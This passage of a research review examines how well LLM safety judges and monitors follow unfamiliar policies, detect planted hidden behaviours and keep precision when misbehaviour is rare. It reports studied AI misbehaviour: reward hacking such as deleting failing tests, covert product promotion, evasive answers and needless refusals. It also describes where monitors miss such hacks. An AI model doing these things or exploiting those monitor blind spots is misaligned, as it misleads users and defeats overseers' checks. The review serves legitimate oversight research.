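These results are the main evidence that judges apply a trained-in boundary whatever the prompt says. They also show how a test can hide it. Consider a judge that has learned the base definition perfectly and never reads its policy:

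accuracy = share of items on which the policy and the trained-in boundary agree

If a new policy changes the correct verdict for 15% of items, a judge that ignores the policy and always gives the conventional verdict still scores 85%. If the policy resembles those of the large AI developers, the judge scores close to 100%, and its owner may credit the policy text for the result. Rerunning the test without the policy helps check this. If accuracy stays the same, the policy may have no effect, and only items on which it departs from convention can show whether the judge follows it.

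The claim that judges "cannot adapt" fits user requests shown alone much better than it fits replies. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe items flagged and the share of safe items passed. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. When the judges saw only the requests from MultilingualPrompts, their average score was 67.2% under the base definition, 57.5% under variant A and 54.1% under variant B. When they also saw a model's reply and judged that instead, the scores were 72.6%, 68.9% and 68.4%. On Sorry-Bench, where variant A instead made two types of request acceptable, the score rose from 78.2% to 80.2%.

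The judges' base score was 67%, so they misjudged many requests before anyone changed the policy. Some verdicts that should have flipped could have stayed the same because the judges misread the message in step h, rather than because they ignored the policy in step g.

### A policy about ball sports

Alloula and colleagues included the ball-sports definition to check whether judges can follow an arbitrary policy. They generated 240 conversations, of which 100 were about ball sports, 40 about other sports and 100 about unrelated subjects such as photosynthesis. Most judges scored above 95%. Llama Guard and Nemotron did much worse, although both accept a policy in the prompt.

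The researchers then applied the same policy to MultilingualPrompts. None of those requests mentions sport, so every verdict should be "safe", even for the 310 harmful ones. Most judges got this right, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model from Cohere, got 15% to 45% of the verdicts wrong, and Nemotron also got more than 15% wrong. A judge that ignored the policy and flagged exactly the 310 harmful requests would get 40% wrong, so the policy hardly changed the verdicts of the worst judges.

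The success of the other judges is harder to explain. The researchers describe the ball-sports policy as unrelated to what the judges learned in training, but it directly contradicts that training on harmful requests. If most judges can label hate speech safe because the policy is about ball sports, then a policy can shift the boundary they learned in training.

It may work more like a default. If a policy has the usual headings, such as self-harm and sexual content, the judge could give its usual verdicts and overlook an unusual exception under one of them. A policy with no familiar headings would leave the judge with only the written rule. The experiments don't test this explanation, but it fits both results.

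### Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with numbers

The researchers also disguised the task with a new prompt that asked the judge to sort each request into category 1 or category 2. The prompt kept the same five topics but did not mention safety. Under the two variants, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, but still fewer than the policies required.

The researchers conclude that the association with safety makes judges hard to steer. However, the new numbered prompt also states the policy more clearly. The original prompt defines low and high severity for each topic and separately states that high severity means unsafe, so the judge has to combine two rules. The numbered prompt lists what belongs in each category under every topic. Testing a prompt with this clearer layout and the words "safe" and "unsafe" would separate the two effects, but the researchers don't report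 such a test.

More flips did not always mean better verdicts. These are the balanced accuracies, in percent, against the labels for each variant:

| Material judged | A, safe/unsafe | A, 1/2 | B, safe/unsafe | B, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultilingualPrompts, request | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| MultilingualPrompts, reply | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
| NovelPrompts, request | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
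| NovelPrompts, reply | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Sorry-Bench, reply | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

Numeric labels improved eight of the ten scores, but the median change was only 2 points. The largest gain was 10.6 points. The largest loss was 19 points, which left the judges scoring slightly below what they would get by always giving the same verdict. Numeric labels are worth trying when a policy departs from convention, but a developer would need labelled examples to check whether the numbers help. Alloula and colleagues also warn that a judge that adapts more easily is more vulnerable to incorrect information in its prompt.

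### Explaining new slang

For each item in NovelPrompts, annotators wrote a short explanation of the new term or event. Adding the explanation to the prompt raised the judges' F1 score by an average of 0.06, or about 10%. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. With explanations, Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command A performed about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Explanations taken from other items did not notably change performance, so the gain seems to come from the information itself and not just from a longer prompt. On MultilingualPrompts, explaining local terms did not consistently help, probably because most judges could already interpret them.

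To estimate what information the judges already had, the researchers counted how often each item's rarest word appears in a large sample of web text. Verdicts changed more often on items with rare words. Word rarity is a crude measure, since a common word can acquire a new meaning. The name "LeBron" is common, for example, but 38% of verdicts on one request flipped when slang gave the name a sexual meaning.

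A glossary in the judge prompt can therefore keep a judge usable as language changes. But context-sensitivity and steerability were not significantly correlated, so a judge that uses a glossary well may not follow an unusual policy.

### Why did the strict-to-lenient test move so many verdicts?

These results seem to contradict those of Weng and colleagues, whose judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts when a lenient policy replaced a strict one. Their sample is an obvious suspect. About a quarter of the trajectories in that test were ambiguous cases, where the two human labels differ, compared with about a tenth in the full ASSEBench collection. Ambiguous cases did flip more often, but one can correct for this by reweighting the results:

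expected flips = 0.9 × flip rate on clear cases + 0.1 × flip rate on ambiguous cases

| Judge | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases | Measured overall | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7% | 70.0% | 61.5% | 59.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.0% | 78.0% | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 32.0% |

The correction makes almost no difference. Verdicts also flipped on ATBench (25% to 71%) and under a second pair of policies (45% to 60%).

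The judges' balanced accuracy on bare requests was even lower under variant B, which only lowers the threshold to include neutral information, than under variant A, which reverses a category by making all self-harm content safe. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that judges can move a threshold but can't reverse a category.

The distance between the policies is a better explanation. Alloula and colleagues compared each variant with a base definition that the judges already agreed with. Weng and colleagues compared two policies on opposite sides of their base policy, with opposite defaults for doubtful cases, so a judge could change many verdicts by following the default without applying the individual rules closely.

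The pattern of flips supports this. If the judges had followed the human labels, they would have changed their verdicts on the 50 ambiguous trajectories and left the 150 clear ones alone. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 141 verdicts, but only 39 were on ambiguous cases. Across the four judges, 27% to 36% of flips were on ambiguous cases, compared with the 25% expected from random flipping. Even allowing for the different policy texts behind the human labels, the judges did not reliably identify the cases where people's verdicts changed. They adjusted too much overall, while the judges given variants A and B adjusted too little.

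The type of material may matter too. Developers train chat models extensively on which user requests to refuse, so the boundary they learn may be sharper for a bare request than for a record of an agent's actions. The smaller drop in accuracy on replies is consistent with this. Neither study tested both kinds of material with both kinds of policy change. No model was a judge in both studies, so a difference between model generations could also explain the results, although a Claude model was among the least responsive in each study.

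### When a detailed rubric helps

Evidence from ordinary quality ratings also suggests that judges often rely on what they already know. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Evaluator* that judges "benefit only little from highly detailed instructions". They also tested perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model and requires no judge prompt. It sometimes matched human ratings better than prompting did, especially for writing quality.

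Clarifying a rubric can also make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports this result for rubrics clarified without any human labels. A developer who edits a policy until several judges agree may therefore only have made them agree on the wrong answer. According to the same paper, Sharma and colleagues found in 2025 that concrete examples improved a rubric, while having a language model expand the criteria made it worse.

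The policy text makes a large difference when the judge can't already know the rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops coding agents from leaking data. On 927 test prompts, its accuracy was 96.8% with the full policy, 64.6% with a one-line instruction and 61.4% with irrelevant text of the same length as the policy. The paper's detection and false alarm rates imply a smaller gap, with accuracy of about 83% for the one-line instruction, but the policy clearly helps either way. Writing the same rules as JSON lowered accuracy to 90.7%.

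### Testing policy-reading judges on new policies

Some developers train judges to apply rules the judges haven't seen before. *DynaGuard* (2025) presents a family of such judges, fine-tuned from Qwen3 models. It reports that the 8-billion-parameter version had the best average score across six existing safety benchmarks and DynaBench, the paper's own test with unseen rules.

*LPG* (2026), which proposes a competing judge, tested DynaGuard-8B and two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of which reasons before answering, with a full list of rules and with no rules. Removing the rules lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 points, and F1 fell below 6% for all three judges because they called almost everything safe. In the experiment by Alloula and colleagues, deleting the definition hardly affected accuracy. The results probably differ because the base definition in that experiment matched what the judges had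 learned, while the rules in *LPG* did not.

*LPG* then removed only the rule that each unsafe item violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases and its reasoning version in 82%, but DynaGuard-8B switched in only 36%. DynaGuard flags nothing without rules in its prompt, yet it often keeps flagging an item after the relevant rule is removed. Specialised training may have taught it which kinds of content usually break rules. The comparison is not entirely fair, because this test favours judges that call most things safe, and with the full rules Qwen3-4B had a much lower F1 than DynaGuard.

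Training on more policies doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies from a benchmark's training set raised a small judge's score on the same benchmark's test set from 64.8 to 70.3, but barely improved its scores on ATBench and DynaBench. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 safety classifiers on policies from eight domains and found that they specialised, so a good result in one domain is weak evidence of how a classifier will do in another. IBM's Granite Guardian models, for example, did well in finance, education and human resources.

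Image judges can fail more severely. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained models on one of five policy levels and tested them on all five. After ordinary fine-tuning on the policy at one end of the scale, a model labeled every image safe and scored 0% on the other four. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts instead of training the model to copy example answers, only partly fixed the problem.

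The benchmark in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) exposes this kind of failure. It pairs the same image with two policies that require opposite verdicts, counts the pairs for which the judge gets both verdicts right, and keeps some policy definitions out of training. A judge that ignores its policy gives the same verdict both times, so it fails the pair even if the boundary it learned in training matches one of the two policies exactly.

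## Experiments that withhold the list of categories

A judge given an unfamiliar policy still has a definition of what counts as unsafe, but an auditor searching for unknown problems has no such definition to give the judge. Srivastav and colleagues measured how much this matters for hidden intentions, using the three prompts from the kettle example: one names the category, one defines all ten categories, and one lists none.

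### Planting ten behaviours

The researchers planted the behaviours themselves so that they would know the right answers in advance. They instructed two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2 3B, to misbehave on certain topics and answer normally on the rest. In one setup, the model promoted Mercedes whenever a question was about cars, and in another it refused to discuss pizza. Each category had two setups and 400 prompts, half of which triggered the behaviour, for a total of 4,000.

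The study labels a response harmful if the model was instructed to misbehave on that topic. Three annotators, two of whom co-wrote the study, checked 40 responses per category without seeing these labels. Their majority verdict matched the label for 95% of responses on average, but for only 87.5% in each of two categories, needless refusals and insecure code. GPT-4.1 disagreed with the labels on 11% of responses even when it was given the category, so wrong labels could account for almost half of its apparent errors.

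The code labels are a particular problem because a small model may write insecure code without being told to. If all the wrong labels were on programs labeled secure, a quarter of those programs would be insecure. That would explain most of the 34% that GPT-4.1 appeared to flag wrongly.

### Ten judges with and without the category

The error rates below are percentages, averaged over the ten categories:

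| Judge | F1, category named | FPR | FNR | F1, no categories | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 44 | 3 | 0.69 | 90 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.81 | 8 | 23 | 0.76 | 20 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 10 | 12 | 0.77 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.89 | 17 | 8 | 0.78 | 48 | 7 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.87 | 8 | 15 | 0.69 | 4 | 40 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.88 | 13 | 12 | 0.75 | 50 | 9 |
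| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.86 | 12 | 14 | 0.79 | 22 | 18 |
| o3 | 0.81 | 10 | 22 | 0.57 | 3 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.89 | 15 | 7 | 0.75 | 66 | 2 |
| Magistral Medium | 0.87 | 14 | 13 | 0.77 | 44 | 10 |

Without the category, F1 fell for every judge, by 0.13 on average, but the judges made different kinds of errors. o3 missed 52% of the planted behaviours, up from 22%, and flagged hardly any harmless responses. Claude Opus 4 missed almost none of the planted behaviours but flagged 66% of harmless responses, up from 15%. GPT-4.1 got moderately worse at both catching planted behaviours and clearing harmless responses.

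Without the category, six of the ten judges missed no more planted behaviours than they did with it, but they raised many more false alarms.

o3 ranks last in the table by F1, partly because half the responses were harmful. In such a sample, a judge that flags every response has an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than o3's 0.57. By accuracy, o3 (72%) ranks above Claude Opus 4 (66%).

The last five judges in the table are reasoning models, and as a group they did no better than the others. Srivastav and colleagues read QwQ-32B's reasoning and report that it often led the model to judge manipulation as benign. But the model's error rates suggest that its main problem was flagging harmless responses. Without the category, it flagged half of them and missed only 9% of planted behaviours, fewer than it missed with the category.

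### Why vague answers account for much of the drop

The averages hide large differences between categories. These are GPT-4.1's F1 scores under all three prompts:

| Category | Planted behaviour | Category named | All ten defined | No categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Evasive answers about AI or exercise | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Authority bias | Invented credentials on law or science | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
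| Safetyism | Refusing to discuss pizza or plants | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Simulated consensus | False consensus on fasting or swimming | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Unsafe coding | Vulnerable Python or Java | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Commercial manipulation | Promoting Mercedes or Lenovo | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Political manipulation | Extremist views on immigration or equality | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Selective personalisation | Reinforcing the user's views on electric cars or remote work | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
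| Emotional manipulation | Inducing guilt about food or work | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Disinformation | False claims about China or Russia | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

One category, strategic vagueness, accounts for 63% of the drop in GPT-4.1's average F1 when the prompt lists no categories. Over the other nine categories, its F1 falls only from 0.89 to 0.84. The F1 of GPT-5.4, the newest judge in the study, falls from 0.84 to 0.75 over all ten categories but only from 0.86 to 0.84 over those nine. The result for o3 is more robust, since its F1 still falls from 0.83 to 0.63 over the same nine.

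Without a category list, GPT-4.1 missed 96% of the vague answers, and o3 and Mistral Medium 3 missed all of them. A lack of information can't fully explain these misses, because the category-agnostic prompt includes vague phrasing as a cue.

More likely, the judges detected the hedging but did not count it as a fault. In one of the planted examples, a user asks whether exercise can lower blood pressure. The answer says that it "may potentially" help, refers to various experts and recommends seeing a healthcare professional. Many readers would call that ordinary caution, and a judge that learned to write in the same style is even less likely to flag it. Training seems to have set what the judges count as a fault, and the cue in the prompt did not change it.

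The opposite happened with commercial manipulation, where all ten judges missed fewer product promotions when the prompt did not name the category. GPT-4.1's false-negative rate fell from 32% to 3.5%, and o3's from 64% to 44%. False alarms rose for every judge, but F1 still improved for six.

The detailed description may have narrowed what the judge looked for. A judge that checks a promotional mention of Mercedes against the five listed forms of commercial manipulation could classify it as just a recommendation. With the general prompt, the judge only has to detect that the answer favours one brand. Naming the category might therefore make the judge more likely to miss the problem in the kettle answer.

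### The prompts also ask different questions

The category-specific and category-agnostic prompts differ in the question the judge must answer as well as in the information they provide, although Srivastav and colleagues attribute the drop in F1 to removing prior knowledge about the type of manipulation. With the category-specific prompt for safetyism, which never mentions manipulation, the judge decides whether the response answers the user's question. With the one for unsafe coding, it decides whether the code is vulnerable. With the category-agnostic prompt, it looks for hidden intentions and considers whether suspicious elements "seem intentional or incidental".

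One planted response to a question about pizza suggests talking about travel instead. It clearly doesn't answer the question, but whether it reveals a hidden intention is debatable. When asked whether such responses answered the question, o3 missed 1% of the refusals, but it missed 88% when asked to look for hidden intentions.

A fairer comparison would ask the same question in every condition, such as whether anything is wrong with the response. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of o3's decline comes from the missing category and how much from a narrow reading of "hidden intentions". A real audit would have the same problem, because even the most general question has to use some word for what the auditor wants to find.

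### All ten definitions in one prompt

An auditor who doesn't know which problem to expect can still give the judge every known category at once. Srivastav and colleagues tested this with three judges:

| Judge | Prompt | FPR | FNR | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Category named | 10% | 12% | 0.89 | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten defined | 29% | 9% | 0.83 | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | No categories | 19% | 20% | 0.77 | 80% |
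| GPT-5.4 | Category named | 11% | 18% | 0.84 | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten defined | 21% | 18% | 0.78 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | No categories | 10% | 27% | 0.75 | 82% |
| o3 | Category named | 10% | 22% | 0.81 | 84% |
| o3 | All ten defined | 13% | 33% | 0.71 | 77% |
| o3 | No categories | 3% | 52% | 0.57 | 72% |

For all three judges, F1 with the full list lies between the other two scores. The researchers conclude that the missing list explains only part of the difficulty. The list looks less helpful when measured by accuracy, which for GPT-5.4 can be calculated from the average error rates. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, adding the ten definitions reduced misses about as much as it increased false alarms. Only o3 clearly became more accurate.

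The comparison between model generations also depends on whether it uses F1 or accuracy. Without a category list, GPT-5.4 has a lower F1 than GPT-4.1 but is slightly more accurate, and it flags less of both the harmful and the harmless content. Srivastav and colleagues cite the lower F1 as evidence that greater capability doesn't help.

Judges often missed behaviors even when the list defined them. The full list explicitly describes hedging and needless refusal, but GPT-5.4 missed 97% of the vague answers, and o3 missed 75% of the vague answers and 72% of the refusals. The prompt may have contributed by telling the judge to weigh whether a cue is "a genuine covert steer" or incidental phrasing.

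#### Are the false alarms real?

Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because each response has a label for only one category. If an answer from the political set is not politically manipulative but is evasive, a judge that flags it for vagueness is right but is marked wrong. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It affects the prompts unequally, since a judge that looks only for political manipulation won't flag vagueness.

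GPT-4.1 flagged 88% of the supposedly harmless answers in the political set when the prompt defined all ten categories, 25% when it listed none, and 1% when it named the political category. Given the same answers and the same ten definitions, GPT-5.4 flagged only 6%, so at least one of the judges is wrong about many of the answers. GPT-4.1's higher rate could be correct if most of the answers contain other kinds of hidden intention. The prompt also asks for a justification, so the justifications would show which category each judge applied, but the study doesn't report a breakdown by category.

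### Running ten separate judges

Since judges do best when they know the category, an auditor could run ten category-specific judges on every response and flag it if any of them objects. The false alarms then add up. If each judge has an FPR of 10% and the errors are independent, the share of harmless responses with at least one flag is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^10 = 0.65

To keep the combined false positive rate (FPR) at 10%, each judge would need an FPR of about 1%. GPT-4.1 reached that level in four of the ten categories. With its actual FPRs, the combined rate would be 68%, or 51% without the code judge, which doesn't apply to most text.

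Independence is a strong assumption. If the same responses misled all ten judges, the combined rate could stay at 10%. The calculation also assumes that a judge makes mistakes as often on other categories' material as on its own, and the study doesn't report testing this.

With all ten definitions in one prompt, GPT-4.1 had a measured false positive rate of 29% and missed only 9% of planted behaviours. One long prompt therefore looks better than ten short ones, unless the short prompts' errors overlap heavily. It also needs a tenth of the calls, but separate judges show which category caused the alarm.

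### How well does the test represent an audit?

Srivastav and colleagues describe their test as a best case. The planted behaviours were overt, and each appeared in a single answer. In one example, a model is asked why oil and water don't mix and introduces itself as a "Senior Scientist with extensive experience in interfacial dynamics". A real model that steered its users might do so over many turns and only with certain people. The researchers also found that the judges' precision fell sharply at low prevalence.

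The artificial setup could also make the task harder than a real audit in some respects. A small model told to be evasive writes text that resembles normal caution, and the text is labelled according to the instruction, whatever its effect on a reader. The researchers also found all ten behaviours in publicly available models that had no such instructions. For example, a DeepSeek model wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet" when comparing two car brands. Human annotators confirmed those cases, but the study doesn't report how the judges would have handled them.

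The judges are also old. The ten in the main comparison all date from 2025, though Srivastav and colleagues published the study in January 2026 and later revised it. The only newer judge is GPT-5.4, whose F1 over nine of the ten categories fell only slightly without the list. Repeating the experiment with current models and a fixed question would be valuable.

A result from agent monitoring suggests a smaller effect. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for intervening early against rogue agents, removed all examples of one category at a time from a judge's prompt. Its measure of early intervention fell by only 0.02 on average. Removing examples is a milder change than removing a category's name and definition, so the result is better evidence about the effect of worked examples than about the effect of category lists.

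*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) studied judges whose reports guide the revision of a text. With a "blind" judge, which had no model of the world it was judging, the pass rate fell from 85% to 68% over three rounds of revision. With the best kind of report from an informed judge, the rate rose to 93%, compared with 90% with no report. Most of the gap between blind and informed judges closed well before the judge had complete information. If that carried over to safety judging, a partial list of categories could provide much of the benefit of a full one, but the tasks differ enough that someone would have to test it.

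### Comparison in place of a list

A category list shows a judge what misbehaviour looks like. Examples of ordinary behaviour can also help a judge recognise misbehaviour, because anything unusual stands out against them. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test.

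The TRACE benchmark contains 517 trajectories of coding agents, 268 of them with at least one hack. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the trajectories from a taxonomy of 54 kinds of hack, and three software engineers reviewed them. The judges did not receive the taxonomy. Their prompt contained a definition of reward hacking, four examples and an instruction to describe any hack in their own words. Each judge received the trajectories one at a time or in clusters of five or ten.

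GPT-5.2, the best judge, had a macro F1 of 45% on single trajectories and 63% on clusters. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest trajectories, so 63% is not the share of all hacks detected, as the paper sometimes describes it. The 45% is poor, because a judge that called every trajectory in TRACE honest would score about 33%.

Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most, scoring 34 points higher on clusters of ten trajectories than on single trajectories. On single trajectories it had perfect precision but very low recall. It evidently needed other trajectories for comparison before labeling one a hack.

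#### What made the clusters easier?

The prompt's wording, as well as comparison, could explain the improvement. The only detection prompt printed in the paper instructs the judge to compare multiple trajectories and identify "outliers". That instruction makes no sense for a single trajectory and may have lowered the single-trajectory scores.

The word "outliers" also implies that a cluster contains some. Deshpande and colleagues varied the share of honest trajectories from 25% to 90%, and even at 90%, a cluster of ten contains one hack. A judge that always flags the most suspicious trajectory would do well on this test but raise a false alarm on every clean cluster. Adding clusters without hacks would show how much of the gain depends on this hint about prevalence.

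However, comparing trajectories may help more than the TRACE clusters suggest, because each trajectory has its own scenario and a cluster therefore appears to mix different tasks. An auditor could instead give the same agent one task ten times. If one run deleted a test, it would stand out against nine honest solutions.

Comparison works best when honest behaviour is common. The judges got better at identifying the kind of hack as the share of honest trajectories rose. For example, if a target model recommends the Brightwell sachets in one out of ten answers about kettles, that answer stands out from the others. But the recommendation looks normal if it appears in every answer, and the auditor would need answers from a different model to notice it.

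#### The remaining blind spots

The judges had no taxonomy, but the four examples in their prompt still gave them a hint. Two describe changing tests and hardcoding outputs for specific test inputs. These are among the hacks that the judges identified best, with match rates of about 0.6 to 0.95. The rates were between 0 and 0.4 for tool abuse, information leakage and manipulation of coding style, none of which appear by name in the prompt.

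Deshpande and colleagues explain this as a difference between syntax and meaning, because altered tests leave visible patterns, while detecting the other hacks requires understanding intent. The examples in the prompt are another possible reason, but they can't be the only one, since the judges also did well on gaming of test coverage, which the prompt doesn't mention. Another model, told to "be generous", decided whether each description matched the correct category, so the true rates may be lower.

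The researchers also read the judges' reasoning for 34 trajectories per model. The judges often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result or because the agent had been open about what it did. They also classified deliberately poor solutions as ordinary engineering weaknesses, and a more explicit prompt did not change this. As with the vague answers, the judges identified the evidence but applied a different threshold.

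Adding judges from other developers might not fill these gaps. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with one another on 90.9% of verdicts (kappa 0.81), about as often as a single model agreed with itself across three runs (90.1%, kappa 0.80). The three models therefore probably miss many of the same hacks.

### Can training on known problems reveal unknown ones?

Another approach is to train a judge on familiar misbehaviour in the hope that what it learns will generalise. Srivastav and colleagues tried a simple version of this with classifiers trained on embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. They tested the classifiers on the same behaviour with new topics. For instance, a classifier that had learned to recognise refusals about pizza had to find refusals about plants. The classifiers did very well on the topics they had trained on, but on new topics F1 fell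 below 0.15 for several categories.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested whether training a model to detect one kind of misbehaviour helps it detect others. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on insecure code, its miss rate on that category fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code, a category close to reward hacking, rose from 49% to 86%. Training on the full set of 153,581 examples still left the miss rate on specification gaming at 70%. They conclude that training on known misbehaviour doesn't reliably generalise to other kinds.

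Their results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, make it possible to check this against false alarms. The table shows how it handled specification gaming after training on other categories:

| Training data | Code: missed | Code: false alarms | Questions: missed | Questions: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 47% | 37% | 13% |
| Insecure code | 90% | 1% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Harmful answers | 44% | 19% | 35% | 2% |
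| Sycophantic answers | 15% | 79% | 12% | 21% |

Before any training, the model flagged 57% of the gamed code and 47% of the honest code, so it could hardly tell them apart. After training on insecure code it flagged almost nothing, and after training on sycophantic answers, in which a model gives in to a wrong suggestion, it flagged almost everything. Both kinds of training moved the model's threshold for flagging code, but its ability to distinguish gamed code from honest code stayed poor, so the rise in misses after training on insecure code looks worse than it is.

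Training on harmful answers worked better. It more than halved the false alarms on code and cut those on questions from 13% to 2%, without increasing misses much. The training therefore transferred to a kind of misbehaviour outside the training data, although the miss rates alone don't show this. But the benefit seems to depend heavily on the training category, and an auditor who doesn't know the target problem can't tell in advance which category to choose.

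### Building the list from the outputs

The judges in TRACE described each hack in their own words, and another model then matched the description to a category. An auditor without a taxonomy could collect such descriptions, group similar ones, and write a definition for each group. Category-specific judges could then search all the outputs for the new categories. In the kettle example, "recommends a brand that the user didn't ask about" might appear often enough in the descriptions to become a category.

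The list can only include what the judge noticed on the first pass, so recall matters most in that pass. Claude Opus 4, which flagged 98% of the planted behaviours without a list, would be a better choice for this than o3, which flagged 48%. o3 flagged none of the vague answers, so grouping its descriptions could not produce a category for them. But Claude Opus 4 also flagged two-thirds of the harmless responses, so many of the groups would consist of false alarms, and someone would have to read examples from each group.

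One way to test whether this works would be to give an auditor outputs with a hidden behaviour that is missing from every published list, and check whether the behaviour emerges as its own category. The testbed of Srivastav and colleagues already has most of what this requires, since the planted behaviours are known and, under the category-agnostic prompt, the judge has to justify its decisions with examples from the text. But the reported scores use only the yes-or-no decisions, and TRACE scores descriptions against an existing taxonomy. Neither shows whether a judge's descriptions would lead an auditor to a category nobody had thought of.

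## What follows when the behaviour is rare

Half the responses in Srivastav and colleagues' testbed contained a planted behaviour. In a deployed system the share is usually much lower, so most of the responses a judge flags can be false alarms, even if its error rates are the same.

### From error rates to precision

Bayes' rule gives a judge's precision from its recall, its false positive rate (FPR) and the prevalence. The true flags are the recall times the share of harmful items, and the false flags are the FPR times the share of harmless ones. Precision is the true flags divided by all flags:

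precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

When the prompt named the category, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 88% and an FPR of 10%. In a million conversations, those rates would give:

| Prevalence | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 440,000 | 50,000 | 90% |
| 5% | 44,000 | 95,000 | 32% |
| 1% | 8,800 | 99,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 880 | 99,900 | 0.9% |

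In the last row, the judge flags 880 of the 1,000 harmful conversations but also 99,900 harmless ones. Better recall would hardly help, since a judge that caught all 1,000 would still have a precision of only 1%. For half the flags to be correct at the current recall, false flags would have to fall to 880. That requires an FPR of 0.088% (880/999,000), less than a hundredth of GPT-4.1's rate.

Ordinary test sets are too small to show that a judge meets this standard. GPT-4.1 raised no false alarms on the 200 harmless answers in the made-up consensus category, but a judge with a true FPR of 1.5% would also raise none about one time in twenty. At that FPR and a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would be 6%. To show with 95% confidence that an FPR is below 0.088%, a tester would need to see no false alarms on about 3,400 harmless items.

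### When a cautious judge does better

Without a category list, o3 missed about half the planted behaviours but rarely raised a false alarm, and that caution becomes more valuable as the behaviour becomes rarer. The next table applies the error rates of three judges without a category list to a million conversations, 10,000 of them harmful:

| Judge | True flags | False flags | Precision | F1 at 1% | F1 at 50% |
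|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8,000 | 188,100 | 4% | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| o3 | 4,800 | 29,700 | 14% | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9,800 | 653,400 | 1.5% | 0.03 | 0.75 |

At 1% prevalence, o3 and the similarly cautious Mistral Medium 3 have much higher F1 scores than the other eight judges. Someone who chose a judge by its F1 on the balanced test would have rejected both.

About one in seven of the transcripts o3 flags is a real case, compared with one in 25 for GPT-4.1. But o3 misses 5,200 real cases, including any vague answers, which it never flagged.

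### Stress tests at low prevalence

Srivastav and colleagues ran two stress tests for rare behaviours. Both are calculations that apply Bayes' rule to error rates from the balanced testbed, not new measurements on samples where the behaviour was rare.

The first test lowers the prevalence for judges that are given the category. When detecting needless refusals, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 82% and a recall of 99% on the balanced set, but its precision would fall to 18% at 5% prevalence. The second test covers judges that are not given a category, at prevalences of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Most had low precision. The researchers add that most also missed many cases, but this is less convincing because five of the ten judges missed 10% or fewer.

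The low prevalence is an assumption that Srivastav and colleagues consider plausible for most of their categories but did not measure. In their study of publicly available models, they chose five prompts per category that were likely to bring out the behaviour, and every model they tried showed it at least once. If they ran each prompt once, the prevalence in that sample was at least 20%. At 20%, GPT-4.1's precision with the category named would be 69%. An auditor who deliberately provokes a model therefore has an easier task than an operator who scans ordinary traffic, but the auditor can't tell from that sample how often ordinary users encounter the behaviour.

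*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the same calculation to a different task. Its judges see the early steps of an agent's plan, each of which looks innocent on its own, and must predict whether the plan will end in an unethical act. The benchmark assumes a prevalence of 8%, roughly the share of malicious requests in two collections of real chats. The paper acknowledges that the share of users who ask for something malicious is only a proxy for the share of models that misbehave.

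| Judge | Missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 14% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 52% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 45% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 90% |

In the paper, a judge is informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70%. No judge in the table meets both thresholds, although Qwen3-30B-A3B comes within two points. GPT-5.4 meets them in academia, one of the five domains.

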